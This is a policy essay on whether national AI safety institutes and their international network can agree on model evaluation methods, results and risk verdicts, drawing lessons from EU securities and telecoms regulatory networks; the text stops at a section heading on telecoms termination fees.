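# Can a network of national AI safety institutes produce consistent model evaluations?

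## National AI evaluators, their network, and what consistency means

Since 2023, governments have set up public bodies to test the most advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems that a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and sell around the world. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Their official names vary, but all are institutes in the sense of government bodies that test advanced models. The UK has an AI Security Institute, and the EU has an AI Office inside the European Commission. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Ten governments and EU bodies take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,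 Evaluation and Science (the Network), which exists to make their testing more alike and has no authority over them.

Several institutes may test the same model. If they test it differently, one can find it harmless and another can find it alarming, and it is unclear whether a network without authority can prevent this.

### How an institute tests a model

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into computer systems. That question is the objective, and the rest of the evaluation depends on it. The institute picks a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In this example, the benchmark is 100 short programs, each with one security flaw that the model has to find and explain.

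The institute then chooses the settings. It writes the prompt that introduces each task and decides whether the model may run the program or only read it, how long it may work, and how many attempts it gets. Much of this is elicitation, which means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model score badly. How much elicitation a test needs depends on its objective. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of what Network members agreed on in early 2026, distinguishes tests of a model's best-case performance from tests of its performance in expected everyday use.

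The institute runs the model on all 100 programs and keeps logs so that staff can check whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test environment. Free-text explanations are slow to grade by hand, so the institute uses a judge model, a second AI model that compares each answer with an answer key. Suppose the model scores 42 out of 100.

The last step is to interpret that number, since 42 means very little by itself. Staff need to know what an amateur would score without the model, what a professional would score, and whether short programs with one planted flaw resemble the software that attackers face. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) sets out the common guidance that network members have since written on most of the earlier steps, from choosing a benchmark to keeping logs.

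### Method, result and verdict

A second institute runs the same benchmark on the same model and reports 54. Both teams worked carefully, but the first allowed one attempt per program, while the second allowed three and counted a success if any was right.

Suppose the model always solves 30 of the programs, never solves 40, and has a 0.4 chance of solving each of the remaining 30 on any one attempt. With one attempt, its average score is 30 + 30 × 0.4 = 42. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success on each of the remaining programs is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so the same model's average score rises to 30 + 30 × 0.784, or about 54.

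Evaluators have a **consistent method** when they follow the same documented procedure. If both institutes had written down "one attempt" and kept to it, this gap would have disappeared.

They have a **consistent result** when they test the same model and get the same measurement, within stated uncertainty. The last three words matter, because chance alone moves the score: the 30 middling programs can fall either way on a given run. With the numbers above, two runs of an identical procedure land within seven points of each other about 95% of the time. So 42 and 38 are consistent results, and 42 and 54 almost certainly are not. (That margin covers only these 100 programs. A claim about security flaws in general would need a wider one, roughly ten points either side of the score, since another 100 programs might have suited the model better or worse.)

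Institutes can follow the same method and still get different results. Suppose the shared procedure requires a "correct explanation" of each flaw but doesn't specify which judge model to use. If one institute's judge model passes answers that name the flaw without showing how an attacker would exploit it, and the other's fails them, their scores will differ even though both followed the procedure. Different methods can also produce the same result by luck. An institute that allows three attempts but much less time for each might arrive at 42 too, but the two institutes' scores would probably differ on the next model.

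A **consistent verdict** means that evaluators draw the same conclusion about risk from the same measurement. If both institutes report a score of 42, one might conclude that the model adds little to the danger because trained security students score 60. The other might want stronger safeguards before release because the developer's previous model scored 15. Further testing will not settle that disagreement, because it concerns how much risk to accept and how much weight to put on a trend.

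A shared threshold would help only partly. If both institutes treat any score of 40 or more as a cause for concern, scores of 42 and 38 lead to opposite verdicts even though they are consistent. The institutes would have to agree on a rule for handling uncertainty as well as on the threshold.

Institutes can make their methods consistent largely by writing them down. To find out whether their results agree, they have to test the same model, as Network members have done several times since 2024. Consistent verdicts require governments to agree on what counts as dangerous, which is at least as much a political decision as a technical one.

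### Who bears the cost of inconsistency

A developer's engineers have to spend more time on access and support for every extra evaluator. That is tolerable if the findings are consistent. If one institute asks for new safeguards and another sees no problem, the developer has to work out whether the disagreement comes from the number of attempts, the judge model or the attitude to risk, and the two reports may not contain enough detail to tell.

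Where testing is voluntary, inconsistency also gives developers a reason to compare institutes before choosing one. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that some AI companies said they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. A developer could instead prefer an institute whose test settings produce lower scores on dangerous capabilities.

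Governments have the opposite problem of too few tests. A small institute cannot test every new model, and it may not get access to some models before release. It then has to rely on a foreign institute's work, either informally or through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another country's test result without repeating the test. If a government receives only the number 42 under such an agreement, it cannot tell whether its own staff would have reported 54.

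### The Network

The Network began with a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, which leaders representing ten countries and the EU signed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and undertook to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Interoperability is a weaker aim than a single common method, because two different procedures can be interoperable if each institute understands how the other produced its scores.

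The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right, and Kenya joined without having signed. France is a member both by itself and through the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance and inclusion (helping countries with less expertise). Under testing, members planned to build common best practices, perhaps through joint exercises. Under guidance, they planned shared approaches to "interpreting tests of advanced systems". So the founders had at least partly considered all three kinds of consistency, including consistent verdicts. But they hedged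 nearly every commitment, including the one to share results from domestic tests, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name and the UK took on the role of Network Coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. The word "safety" went, and measurement took its place. This looks like a narrowing towards the questions on which members can most easily agree. They do not all describe the purpose in the same way, either. British officials spoke of public trust in AI as the foundation for adopting it. The US standards agency that houses US CAISI, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), presented American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect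 American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Two governments with those aims can share a scoring rule without difficulty. I would be more surprised

 to see them read every score alike.

The Network is based on a statement of intent and a mission statement, not a treaty. In the mission statement, members describe themselves as a "forum". Neither text gives the Network power to set a member's methods, settle a dispute over results or sanction anyone, and neither provides for a secretariat or a budget. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggested joint funding as a way to establish a secretariat, which implies that the Network had none at the time. The December 2025 announcement gave the coordinating work to a member government and mentioned no shared staff or funding.

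Membership also carries no right of access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. A US official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". The administration dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the lapse in access at 17 days and notes that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models.

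The two governments in this episode were the Network's founder and its coordinator. Seventeen days is short, but new models appear every few weeks. An institute that cannot obtain a model cannot produce a consistent result on it, even if the common procedure is good.

### Unequal members

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU AI Office is the exception among the members because it enforces the EU's AI Act and so can oblige developers to cooperate. The members' budgets and staffing vary at least as much as their legal powers. The UK figures below are from 2026, but those for the other members are older, and some cover only setup costs.

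| Member | Regulatory power | Money | Staff or structure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | None | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| US | None | $10 million for 2024/25 | About a dozen staff in 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| EU | Enforces the AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Part of the European Commission | Centre for Future Generations |
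| Canada | None | C$50 million over 2024–2029 | New institute | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore | None | S$50 million grant in 2022 | Existing research centre with a new role | Centre for Future Generations |

The Canadian institute's funding is about C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the UK institute's. The gap is likely to grow, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute in October 2026.

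US CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding. By November the centre had taken its present name, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that still has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

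That last detail matters most for consistency. Most of the leading developers are based in the US, and in September the US government wanted to test their models before anyone else. If the US centre tests first and publishes nothing, other members cannot check its method or compare its results with their own.

Shared software narrows the differences a little. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation framework. An institute with a small budget can run tests on the same software as the best-funded member, but it still has to decide how many attempts to allow, pay for the computing, and get access to the model.

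### Why Europe is the comparison

European governments have long experience with similar arrangements called regulatory networks, which are standing groups of national regulators that coordinate their work while legal powers stay national. These networks work mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that regulators are expected to follow but are not legally bound by. An EU agency, by contrast, is created by EU law, has its own legal personality, staff and budget, and can be given decision-making powers. In securities, telecoms and energy, national regulators first tried to apply common rules consistently through networks, and the EU later strengthened the central institutions in each sector, though by very different amounts. The three cases offer some evidence of how far voluntary coordination goes before governments become dissatisfied with it, and what they are willing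 to replace it with.

The comparison is imperfect. European regulators had a common body of EU law to apply and could compel firms at home to hand over information, while most AI institutes have neither advantage. But the regulators had to agree on how to interpret and enforce legislation, whereas the institutes first have to agree on a measurement, which scientists in different countries often manage without any regulator above them.

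## Securities: from a committee of regulators to the European Securities and Markets Authority

Securities regulators oversee the markets in shares, bonds and investment funds. They license brokers and exchanges, check what companies tell investors and pursue insider dealing. In the 1990s each EU country's own regulator did this work, even where the rules came from EU directives, which governments write into national law. In December 1997 the regulators set up an informal group, the Forum of European Securities Commissions (FESCO), to work out common standards. FESCO had no powers, and its members' promises to one another were not legally binding.

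In July 2000 EU finance ministers asked seven experts, chaired by the economist Alexandre Lamfalussy, how to reform this arrangement. The group, the Committee of Wise Men (2001), found almost everyone agreed that countries were implementing the same rules differently, so the same type of business got different treatment. Some governments wanted a European counterpart to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and European Sources Online (2000) expected French and Belgian ministers to press for one. The Committee thought a single regulator impractical for the time being and proposed four levels of work instead. Legislators would set broad principles, the European Commission would add detailed rules on the regulators' advice, the regulators would cooperate to apply those rules consistently, and the Commission would take action against governments that broke them.

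The third level, cooperation among regulators, is the one that resembles the AI Network. The Committee wanted regulators to make non-binding decisions by consensus at this level, because it thought they would only implement what they had all accepted. It had rejected unanimity for the second level, partly because that could lead to lowest-common-denominator agreements. The Committee added that if a review in 2004 found that the approach had no prospect of success, the EU might change its treaties and create a single regulator.

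### A committee that members could ignore

The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) replaced FESCO in June 2001. It issued guidelines and standards on how to apply EU rules. Its review panel then compared what each member had done, first through self-assessments and later through peer reviews, in which regulators examined one another's work. If two regulators disagreed about a cross-border case, CESR could mediate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision establishing the Committee of European Securities Regulators* (2009), which replaced the founding decision of 2001, kept the guidelines non-binding and the mediation voluntary.

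The 2009 decision allowed members to decide by qualified majority when they could not reach consensus, with larger countries' votes counting for more. But an outvoted regulator could still decline to follow the majority, as long as it was "prepared to present the reasons for this choice".

Sometimes a regulator could not comply even if it wanted to, because its powers came from its national parliament. If CESR members agreed that regulators should fine companies for late disclosure, a regulator without the power to fine had to wait for new legislation at home.

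CESR compared the powers that governments had given their regulators under the EU directives on prospectuses and market abuse. It put the average degree of equivalence at 93%, but significant differences remained, above all on market abuse. According to CESR figures reprinted in Compliance Week, 28 of 29 jurisdictions could impose criminal sanctions for insider dealing as of October 2007, but only 21 could impose administrative fines, which do not require a criminal conviction. Germany, Austria and Sweden were among the eight that could not. The same trade might therefore lead to an administrative fine in Paris, but to a criminal case or no penalty in Frankfurt.

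The directive allowed this because it required penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but left the amounts to governments, according to Mondo Visione's *CESR identifies the administrative measures and sanctions*. In a later comparison, which Mondo Visione also reported, the fines that regulators had actually imposed on individuals for insider dealing ranged from €64 to €6 million. That range is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, because the smallest fine may have fitted a trivial case. Still, CESR also found a "huge variance" in the fines available under another directive, on investment services, and again attributed it to governments' freedom to set the amounts.

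### How far regulators adopted the standards

CESR did better with its own standards, although they were voluntary. In *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2011) studied three of them, one on investor protection and two on enforcing accounting rules, along with a set of guidelines on cross-border investment funds. CESR's review panel had already scored each regulator on each item, giving 1 if it had turned the voluntary standard into a compulsory domestic rule, 0.5 if it had partially done so and 0 if it had not. Maggetti and Gilardi averaged the scores and used cluster analysis to sort 29 regulators into groups with similar records.

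Except for Hungary, countries followed one of five patterns in adopting the standards of the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR). Britain, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Greece were among those that adopted the standards in full. Belgium and Germany adopted them selectively. Other countries adopted most of them but only in part, or combined selective and partial adoption. Austria and Iceland had adopted nothing except the less demanding fund guidelines. The usual explanations for compliance with EU law did not fit these results. For example, Greece and Cyprus adopted the standards in full although their existing rules were among the furthest from CESR's.

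Maggetti and Gilardi then looked at timing, using the first accounting standard, which dates from 2003. They measured how central each regulator was to the network by counting the years it had shared with others on CESR's board, permanent groups and working groups. The more central regulators, which tended to come from older EU members and from countries with large financial industries, had adopted more of the standard by 2006. Most of the others caught up by 2010. In the authors' regression, a regulator's expected gain over those four years was 0.70 minus 0.65 times its 2006 score. A regulator that started at 0 would be expected to reach 0.70, and one that started at 0.80 would reach 0.98, so a gap of 0.80 would shrink to 0.28. (Some of this is arithmetic. A regulator that had adopted everything by 2006 had no room left to rise.)

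This is fairly good evidence that a network without sanctions can spread a common method. But it took about seven years, and AI institutes test products that developers replace within months. Maggetti and Gilardi also regard their result as a likely ceiling for European regulatory networks, because CESR was the most institutionalised of them and the standard they studied was its most consistently adopted. The study measured what regulators wrote into their rules, not whether two regulators with the same rule would reach the same finding about the same company's accounts, which is closer to what the AI Network needs to know.

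### What the financial crisis exposed

In 2008 the European Commission asked a group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to examine financial supervision in the EU. In February 2009 the de Larosière Group reported serious failures in supervision, several of them involving CESR and its sister committees for banking and insurance, though it did not count supervision among the primary causes of the financial crisis.

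National supervisors had too often kept quiet about weaknesses in the firms they oversaw, which eroded the supervisors' trust in one another. Peer review was still at an early stage and had proved ineffective for challenging a supervisor's decisions. When Icelandic banks expanded abroad through branches, the host countries had few ways to question the Icelandic supervisor's judgement. The committees also had too few resources to do much peer review or to spot risks across a whole sector.

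The committees' most basic problem was that they had no legal power to take decisions. The Group gave the example of short selling, in which a trader borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In the autumn of 2008 many governments feared that short selling was driving down bank shares, but the committees could not agree on and implement a common response. The Group thought this unsurprising, because a body that cannot take decisions has little reason to develop the habits and procedures for taking them fast.

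It recommended turning the three committees into European authorities, which would have more resources, set binding standards and settle disputes between national supervisors through binding mediation. It warned that without binding mediation, countries might start to restrict firms whose home supervisors they distrusted. Day-to-day supervision would stay national, except for a few types of firm that operate across the EU, such as credit rating agencies and the companies that settle trades. EU leaders backed the plan within weeks, the European Commission (2009) proposed the legislation that autumn, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) opened in Paris on 1 January 2011.

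Maggetti and Gilardi instead see the change more as an expansion of EU authority, for which the crisis provided an opportunity, than as an admission that the networks had failed. The two accounts can be reconciled, because CESR was reasonably good at spreading standards over several years but no use when its members needed a joint decision within days.

### What ESMA can do

ESMA kept CESR's members, and the heads of the national regulators hold the votes on its main board. But it is an EU agency, and Regulation 1095/2010 gave it several powers that CESR lacked.

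ESMA drafts technical standards, detailed rules on matters such as the data that a firm must include in a transaction report. Once ESMA's board approves a draft by qualified majority and the Commission adopts it, the standard is binding law across the EU, so a regulator that lost the vote can no longer decline to follow it. ESMA's guidelines are still soft law, but each regulator has two months to declare whether it will comply, and ESMA publishes any refusal.

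If a national regulator appears to be breaching EU law, ESMA can investigate and send it a recommendation. The Commission may issue a formal opinion if the regulator has not complied after a month. If the regulator ignores that too, ESMA can in some cases issue a decision directly to the firm concerned. In disputes between regulators, ESMA first tries conciliation, and if that fails it can impose a settlement, the binding mediation that the de Larosière Group had wanted. In an emergency ESMA can order national regulators to act, but only after the Council, where the member governments sit, has declared that an emergency exists.

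ESMA has rarely used its powers over breaches and disputes. One reason is probably that its board members would have to vote against a colleague whose vote they might need the following year.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are the exception because ESMA has supervised them itself since July 2011. It registers them, inspects their offices, fines them and can withdraw their registration. In 2019, it fined three Fitch companies a total of about €5.1 million for breaching rules on conflicts of interest. Direct supervision removes the problem of inconsistent verdicts because only one supervisor reaches a verdict, though that verdict may be wrong. It was also comparatively easy to introduce for rating agencies because there were few large ones, investors in every country used the same ratings, and national regulators had only just begun to supervise them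 and so had little to give up. The first two of those conditions also hold for the developers of advanced AI models.

### The limit on an agency's discretion

EU law limits how much discretion legislators can give a body like ESMA. The limit goes back to *Meroni*, a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scrap subsidy scheme. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levies it had to pay. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution that the treaty had made responsible.

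The UK relied on this doctrine when it challenged one of ESMA's emergency powers. Article 28 of the 2012 short-selling regulation allows ESMA to restrict or ban short selling across the EU. The British government argued that deciding whether markets face a serious enough threat, and what to do about it, involves the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids. It also argued that the treaty provision on harmonising national laws could not support such a power. The Court's Advocate General agreed with the second argument.

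In January 2014 the Court rejected the whole challenge (Case C-270/12). It noted that ESMA, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, was created by the EU legislature, and that its power was subject to conditions. ESMA may act only if there is a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or to financial stability, the threat has cross-border implications, and national regulators have failed to deal with it adequately. It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole EU financial system, and notify the national regulators. Its measures lapse after at most three months unless it renews them. The Court concluded that ESMA's discretion was narrow enough, and open enough to judicial review, to be lawful.

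So legislators can give an agency real power over firms if they specify when and how it may act. That suits decisions with testable conditions, but it would be much harder to reconcile with a general mandate to decide how much risk Europe should accept.

### Is supervision more consistent now?

The rules are certainly more consistent than they were. Those on insider dealing are a good example, although they improved mainly because of new legislation. The Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, requires countries to set the maximum administrative fine for an individual at €5 million or more, though it let countries that already had criminal penalties keep those instead.

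Regulators can still apply the same rules differently. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, ESMA used its Article 28 power for the first time. Across the EU, it lowered the threshold at which investors must report short positions to regulators from 0.2% of a company's share capital to 0.1%. It did not impose a common ban. Six countries, including France, Italy and Spain, banned new short positions, while Germany and others did not. Regulators had the same measurement of the market but drew different conclusions from it. Some of these differences may have been reasonable, since conditions varied between markets.

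ESMA's peer reviews have been more pointed than CESR's. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing from its accounts, ESMA reviewed how the German authorities had applied its guidelines on enforcing accounting rules, which had been in force for years. It found shortcomings in the regulator's independence from the finance ministry and in how the authorities had monitored and examined the company. In 2025 ESMA reviewed Malta's licensing of a crypto company and concluded that the Maltese regulator should have been more thorough before granting the licence, which lets a company do business throughout the EU.

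Such reviews focus on problems, so they cannot show what is typical. In a broader 2022 report on investment funds, the European Court of Auditors concluded that EU action had not yet created a true single market. It also found that ESMA's efforts to make national supervision more consistent had had limited success, partly because ESMA depended on national regulators' cooperation. None of this is a before-and-after measurement, but it suggests that fifteen years with an agency have made the rulebook much more uniform and day-to-day supervision only somewhat more so.

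### The dispute over direct supervision

The Commission already tried to go further in 2017, when it proposed an independent executive board for ESMA and direct supervision of a wider range of firms. Governments rejected the board and let ESMA directly supervise only a few more categories of firm, such as the administrators of critical financial benchmarks.

On 4 December 2025 the Commission tried again to move supervision of some firms to ESMA. Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package* lists them as certain trading platforms, central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller in case one defaults), central securities depositories (which hold and transfer securities) and all crypto-asset service providers. ESMA (2025) welcomed the proposal as a remedy for divergent national rules and supervisory practices. ESMA has an interest in the proposal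 because it would gain the powers, but the Court of Auditors had found much the same problems.

Countries with large financial centres had the most to lose from the plans. Tageblatt's *Risiko scheint einstweilen gebannt* (2026) described them as a risk to Luxembourg's financial centre. According to sources cited in Thiruchelvam's *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight* (2026), Germany pushed to exempt the exchange operator Deutsche Börse from ESMA oversight. The change would also have exempted three other operators.

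Finance ministers agreed on a compromise on 9 October 2026, and Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported that Luxembourg's minister could accept it. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reported that ESMA would supervise only the most significant cross-border trading venues and the major counterparties and depositories. Only the most significant cross-border crypto companies would move to ESMA supervision immediately. A full-time executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would take over decisions on firms under ESMA's direct supervision from the national regulators' representatives. The national regulators' own board would still decide on rules, strategy and the budget.

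Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, called the deal the "biggest move in decades", according to The Irish Times' *EU governments agree on long-stalled capital markets reform* (2026). An industry group led by Euronext, which runs exchanges in several EU countries and would have fewer supervisors to deal with, thought the deal too timid. Srinivasan (2026) reported in November, in *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*, that the group wanted the move to ESMA to take no more than a year.

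On 7 December 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee voted to put all central counterparties and central securities depositories under ESMA, according to Paperjam's *Le Parlement européen veut élargir les pouvoirs de l’Esma*. The committee also adopted a mandate to negotiate with the Council, according to the EPP Group's *Build a real European capital market for European companies*. National regulators will continue to supervise most of these firms until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

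## Telecoms: a central regulator refused, and a stronger network in its place

A year before the EU created ESMA, its governments and Parliament refused to create a similar authority for telecoms and instead strengthened the existing network of national regulators. That network, now called the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), still cannot decide cases.

Telecoms regulators mostly deal with companies that need each other's networks. A new broadband provider may have to rent lines from the former state monopoly, and every operator relies on others to deliver its customers' calls. The regulator decides when a company must open its network and how much it may charge. National regulators began to exchange information in 1997 through the Independent Regulators Group (IRG), an informal body without powers. In 2002, when new EU directives gave them a common set of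 rules, the European Commission set up an official advisory body, the European Regulators Group (ERG), to help them apply those rules consistently.

### How the Commission reviewed national decisions

Under the 2002 rules, a regulator first defines a market, such as wholesale access to broadband lines in its country. It then decides whether any company dominates that market. If one does, the regulator chooses remedies, such as a price cap or a duty to let rivals use the company's lines.

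Before adopting a decision, the regulator had to send a draft to the Commission and the other national regulators, who had a month to comment. It had to take the "utmost account" of their comments but could usually go ahead. The Commission had more power over drafts that departed from its standard list of markets or decided whether a company was dominant. If it had serious doubts about such a draft, it could delay the decision for two more months and then order the regulator to withdraw the draft.

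The Commission could veto a national regulator's finding that a company was dominant, but not the remedies the regulator then imposed, such as the price it set for that company.

### The price of delivering a call

When a customer of one operator calls a customer of another, the caller's operator pays the other a termination fee for delivering the call. The caller can't choose a different network to reach that person, so even a tiny operator has a monopoly over calls to its own customers. Regulators across the EU agreed on this and on the need for a cap on the fee based on cost, but they disagreed about what counted as cost.

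Suppose a mobile network costs €100 million a year to run, and calls from other networks make up 40% of its traffic, or a billion minutes. A regulator that divides all costs by traffic would assign €40 million to those calls and set a fee of 4 cents a minute. Another regulator might count only what the operator would save if it stopped delivering those calls. If that is €10 million, the fee is 1 cent a minute. Both regulators based the fee on cost and used the same accounts, but one fee is four times the other.

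In 2008 mobile termination fees ranged from about 2 cents a minute in Cyprus to about 18 in Bulgaria. Differences in operators' real costs could explain only part of this ninefold gap. If a Cypriot and a Bulgarian operator had each delivered a million minutes of the other's calls at those rates, the Cypriot operator would have paid €180,000 and received €20,000. The ERG agreed that year that operators in the same country should normally charge the same fee, but it let regulators calculate that fee in different ways.

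### The authority that the Commission wanted

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Electronic Communications Market Authority* (2007) blamed much of this kind of inconsistency on how the ERG worked. In practice the group needed all 27 regulators to agree. Agreement was slow, and it was impossible when regulators' opinions or interests differed substantially, so the ERG's papers on controversial subjects offered little more than general statements. The IRG complicated matters further because it had continued to meet alongside the ERG, with seven members from outside the EU, and influenced European regulation without having to report to the Commission.

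The new Authority's board would have consisted of the heads of the national regulators, voting by simple majority. The Commission expected it to employ up to 134 people and cost €28 million a year from its third year, partly because it would absorb the EU's network security agency.

The trade press article *EC unveils super regulator, consumer champion* predicted trouble with both operators and regulators. The Authority, the "super regulator" of the title, would have had little power. It would have advised the Commission on national drafts and issued non-binding guidelines, and it could have made its own decisions only on administering a small range of European telephone numbers. A companion proposal would have transferred more power by extending the Commission's veto to remedies. The Authority would have supplied the expert opinions on which the Commission based its vetoes.

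The Commission estimated the economic benefits at €250–800 million, roughly 10 to 30 times the budgetary cost. Much of that benefit came from an assumed fall in regulatory risk, which would make it cheaper for operators to raise capital. But whether a central authority would make regulation more predictable was one of the points in dispute.

### Why Parliament and the governments refused

Opponents of a central regulator argued that national regulators knew their own markets. In a country where most homes have both a telephone line and a cable television connection, two companies may already compete to sell broadband, so requiring either to give rivals access to its line could be unnecessary. Where the former monopoly owns the only line, rivals need that access.

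The Commission accepted that it could never match the regulators' local knowledge, and gave this as its reason for putting them on the Authority's board. It also argued that many questions, such as how to treat new services, were common to the whole EU, while others, such as permission to lay cables, depended heavily on local conditions.

That reply is convincing on termination fees, where the monopoly is the same everywhere, but less so on broadband access. The opponents' argument would be weaker for AI institutes because a developer sells largely the same model in every country, even if the users and their languages differ.

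Their other main objection concerned independence. EU law required telecoms regulators to be independent of the companies they regulated, and several governments still owned shares in the former monopolies. Critics feared that an authority preparing the Commission's decisions would bring regulators under the influence of another political body. The Commission replied that it would have no vote on the board of regulators. This only partly answered the objection, because the Commission would still have decided whether to block a remedy, whatever the board advised.

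An obvious compromise was to keep the ERG and let it take majority votes. The Commission had considered this and rejected it because such a group could not bind its members. Under the treaty, it said, only the Commission could do that. Many of the plan's opponents did not want binding decisions, so for them this was hardly a drawback.

In September 2008 Parliament voted to replace the proposed Authority with a smaller body of regulators. The governments, meeting in the Council, wanted a still looser group outside the EU's institutions. The European Parliament's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the Office* (2009) records that Parliament and the Council agreed on BEREC at second reading and that the regulation was finally adopted in November 2009.

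### What BEREC added

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1211/2009* (2009) tasked BEREC with spreading good regulatory practice, including common methods and guidelines, and helping national regulators that asked. Much of this continued the ERG's work. But BEREC could normally act by a two-thirds majority, so one or two unwilling regulators could no longer block a position. It also gained a small support office in Riga with its own EU budget.

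The 2009 reform gave BEREC a formal place in the review of national decisions as well. The procedure for remedies, which is still broadly in force, runs as follows:

1. The national regulator consults companies at home, then sends its draft to the Commission, BEREC and the other regulators. They have one month to comment.
2. If the Commission has serious doubts, it says why, and the regulator must wait for up to three more months.
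3. BEREC has six weeks to give an opinion on the Commission's doubts. If it shares them, it works with the regulator to find a better remedy.
4. The regulator amends the draft, withdraws it or keeps it.
5. If the Commission is still dissatisfied, it can recommend that the regulator change or withdraw the draft. The regulator may usually refuse, but it has to justify its refusal.

The Commission kept its veto over market definitions and findings of dominance, but now had to take BEREC's opinion into account before using it. In 2018 the EU extended the veto to two narrow kinds of remedy. One requires network owners, dominant or not, to open more of the wiring in and near buildings to rivals. The other concerns a dominant company's offer to let competitors invest jointly in a new fibre network. The Commission can block a draft remedy of either kind only if BEREC shares its doubts.

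| Rules adopted in | Market definition and dominance | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Commission can block | Commission can comment |
| 2009 | Commission can block after hearing BEREC | Commission can delay the draft and recommend changes after hearing BEREC |
| 2018 | As in 2009 | As in 2009, but Commission can block two kinds of remedy if BEREC agrees |

BEREC's opinions have some influence partly because neither the Commission nor the regulator under review controls them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1971* (2018), which replaced the 2009 regulation, bars Commission experts from the working groups that prepare opinions on national drafts. Adopting an opinion normally requires the votes of two thirds of the board, or 18 of the 27 national regulators. The procedure is still in use, and BEREC's *Opinions* lists a 2026 opinion on a disputed Romanian draft.

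### Why it is still a network

BEREC's support office is an EU agency, but BEREC itself is not. The office collects information, drafts reports and organises meetings. BEREC's board, which has one member from each country's regulator, adopts the opinions and guidelines. The Commission attends board meetings but cannot vote.

Nothing the board adopts binds a company. National regulators must take the utmost account of BEREC's guidelines, and they must explain any departure from guidelines meant to make national decisions more consistent. CESR's members worked under a similar rule. BEREC only gives an opinion in cross-border disputes, whereas ESMA can ultimately impose a settlement.

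The Commission tried again in 2016, proposing to merge BEREC and its office into a single agency. It also sought a veto over any remedy when BEREC shared its doubts. Legislators limited the veto to the two kinds of remedy described above and rejected the merger. The European Parliament's *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC)* (2018) records a vote of 590 to 63, with 23 abstentions, for a text that kept the two bodies separate.

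In the 2018 regulation, Parliament and the governments credited BEREC with a positive contribution but still found "significant disparities" in regulatory practice, sometimes even on subjects that its guidelines covered. According to an evaluation quoted by Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, one reason was that a body composed of national regulators can find it hard to align European aims with national views. Legislators evidently preferred that difficulty to giving an agency the power to overrule the regulators.

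### How termination fees converged

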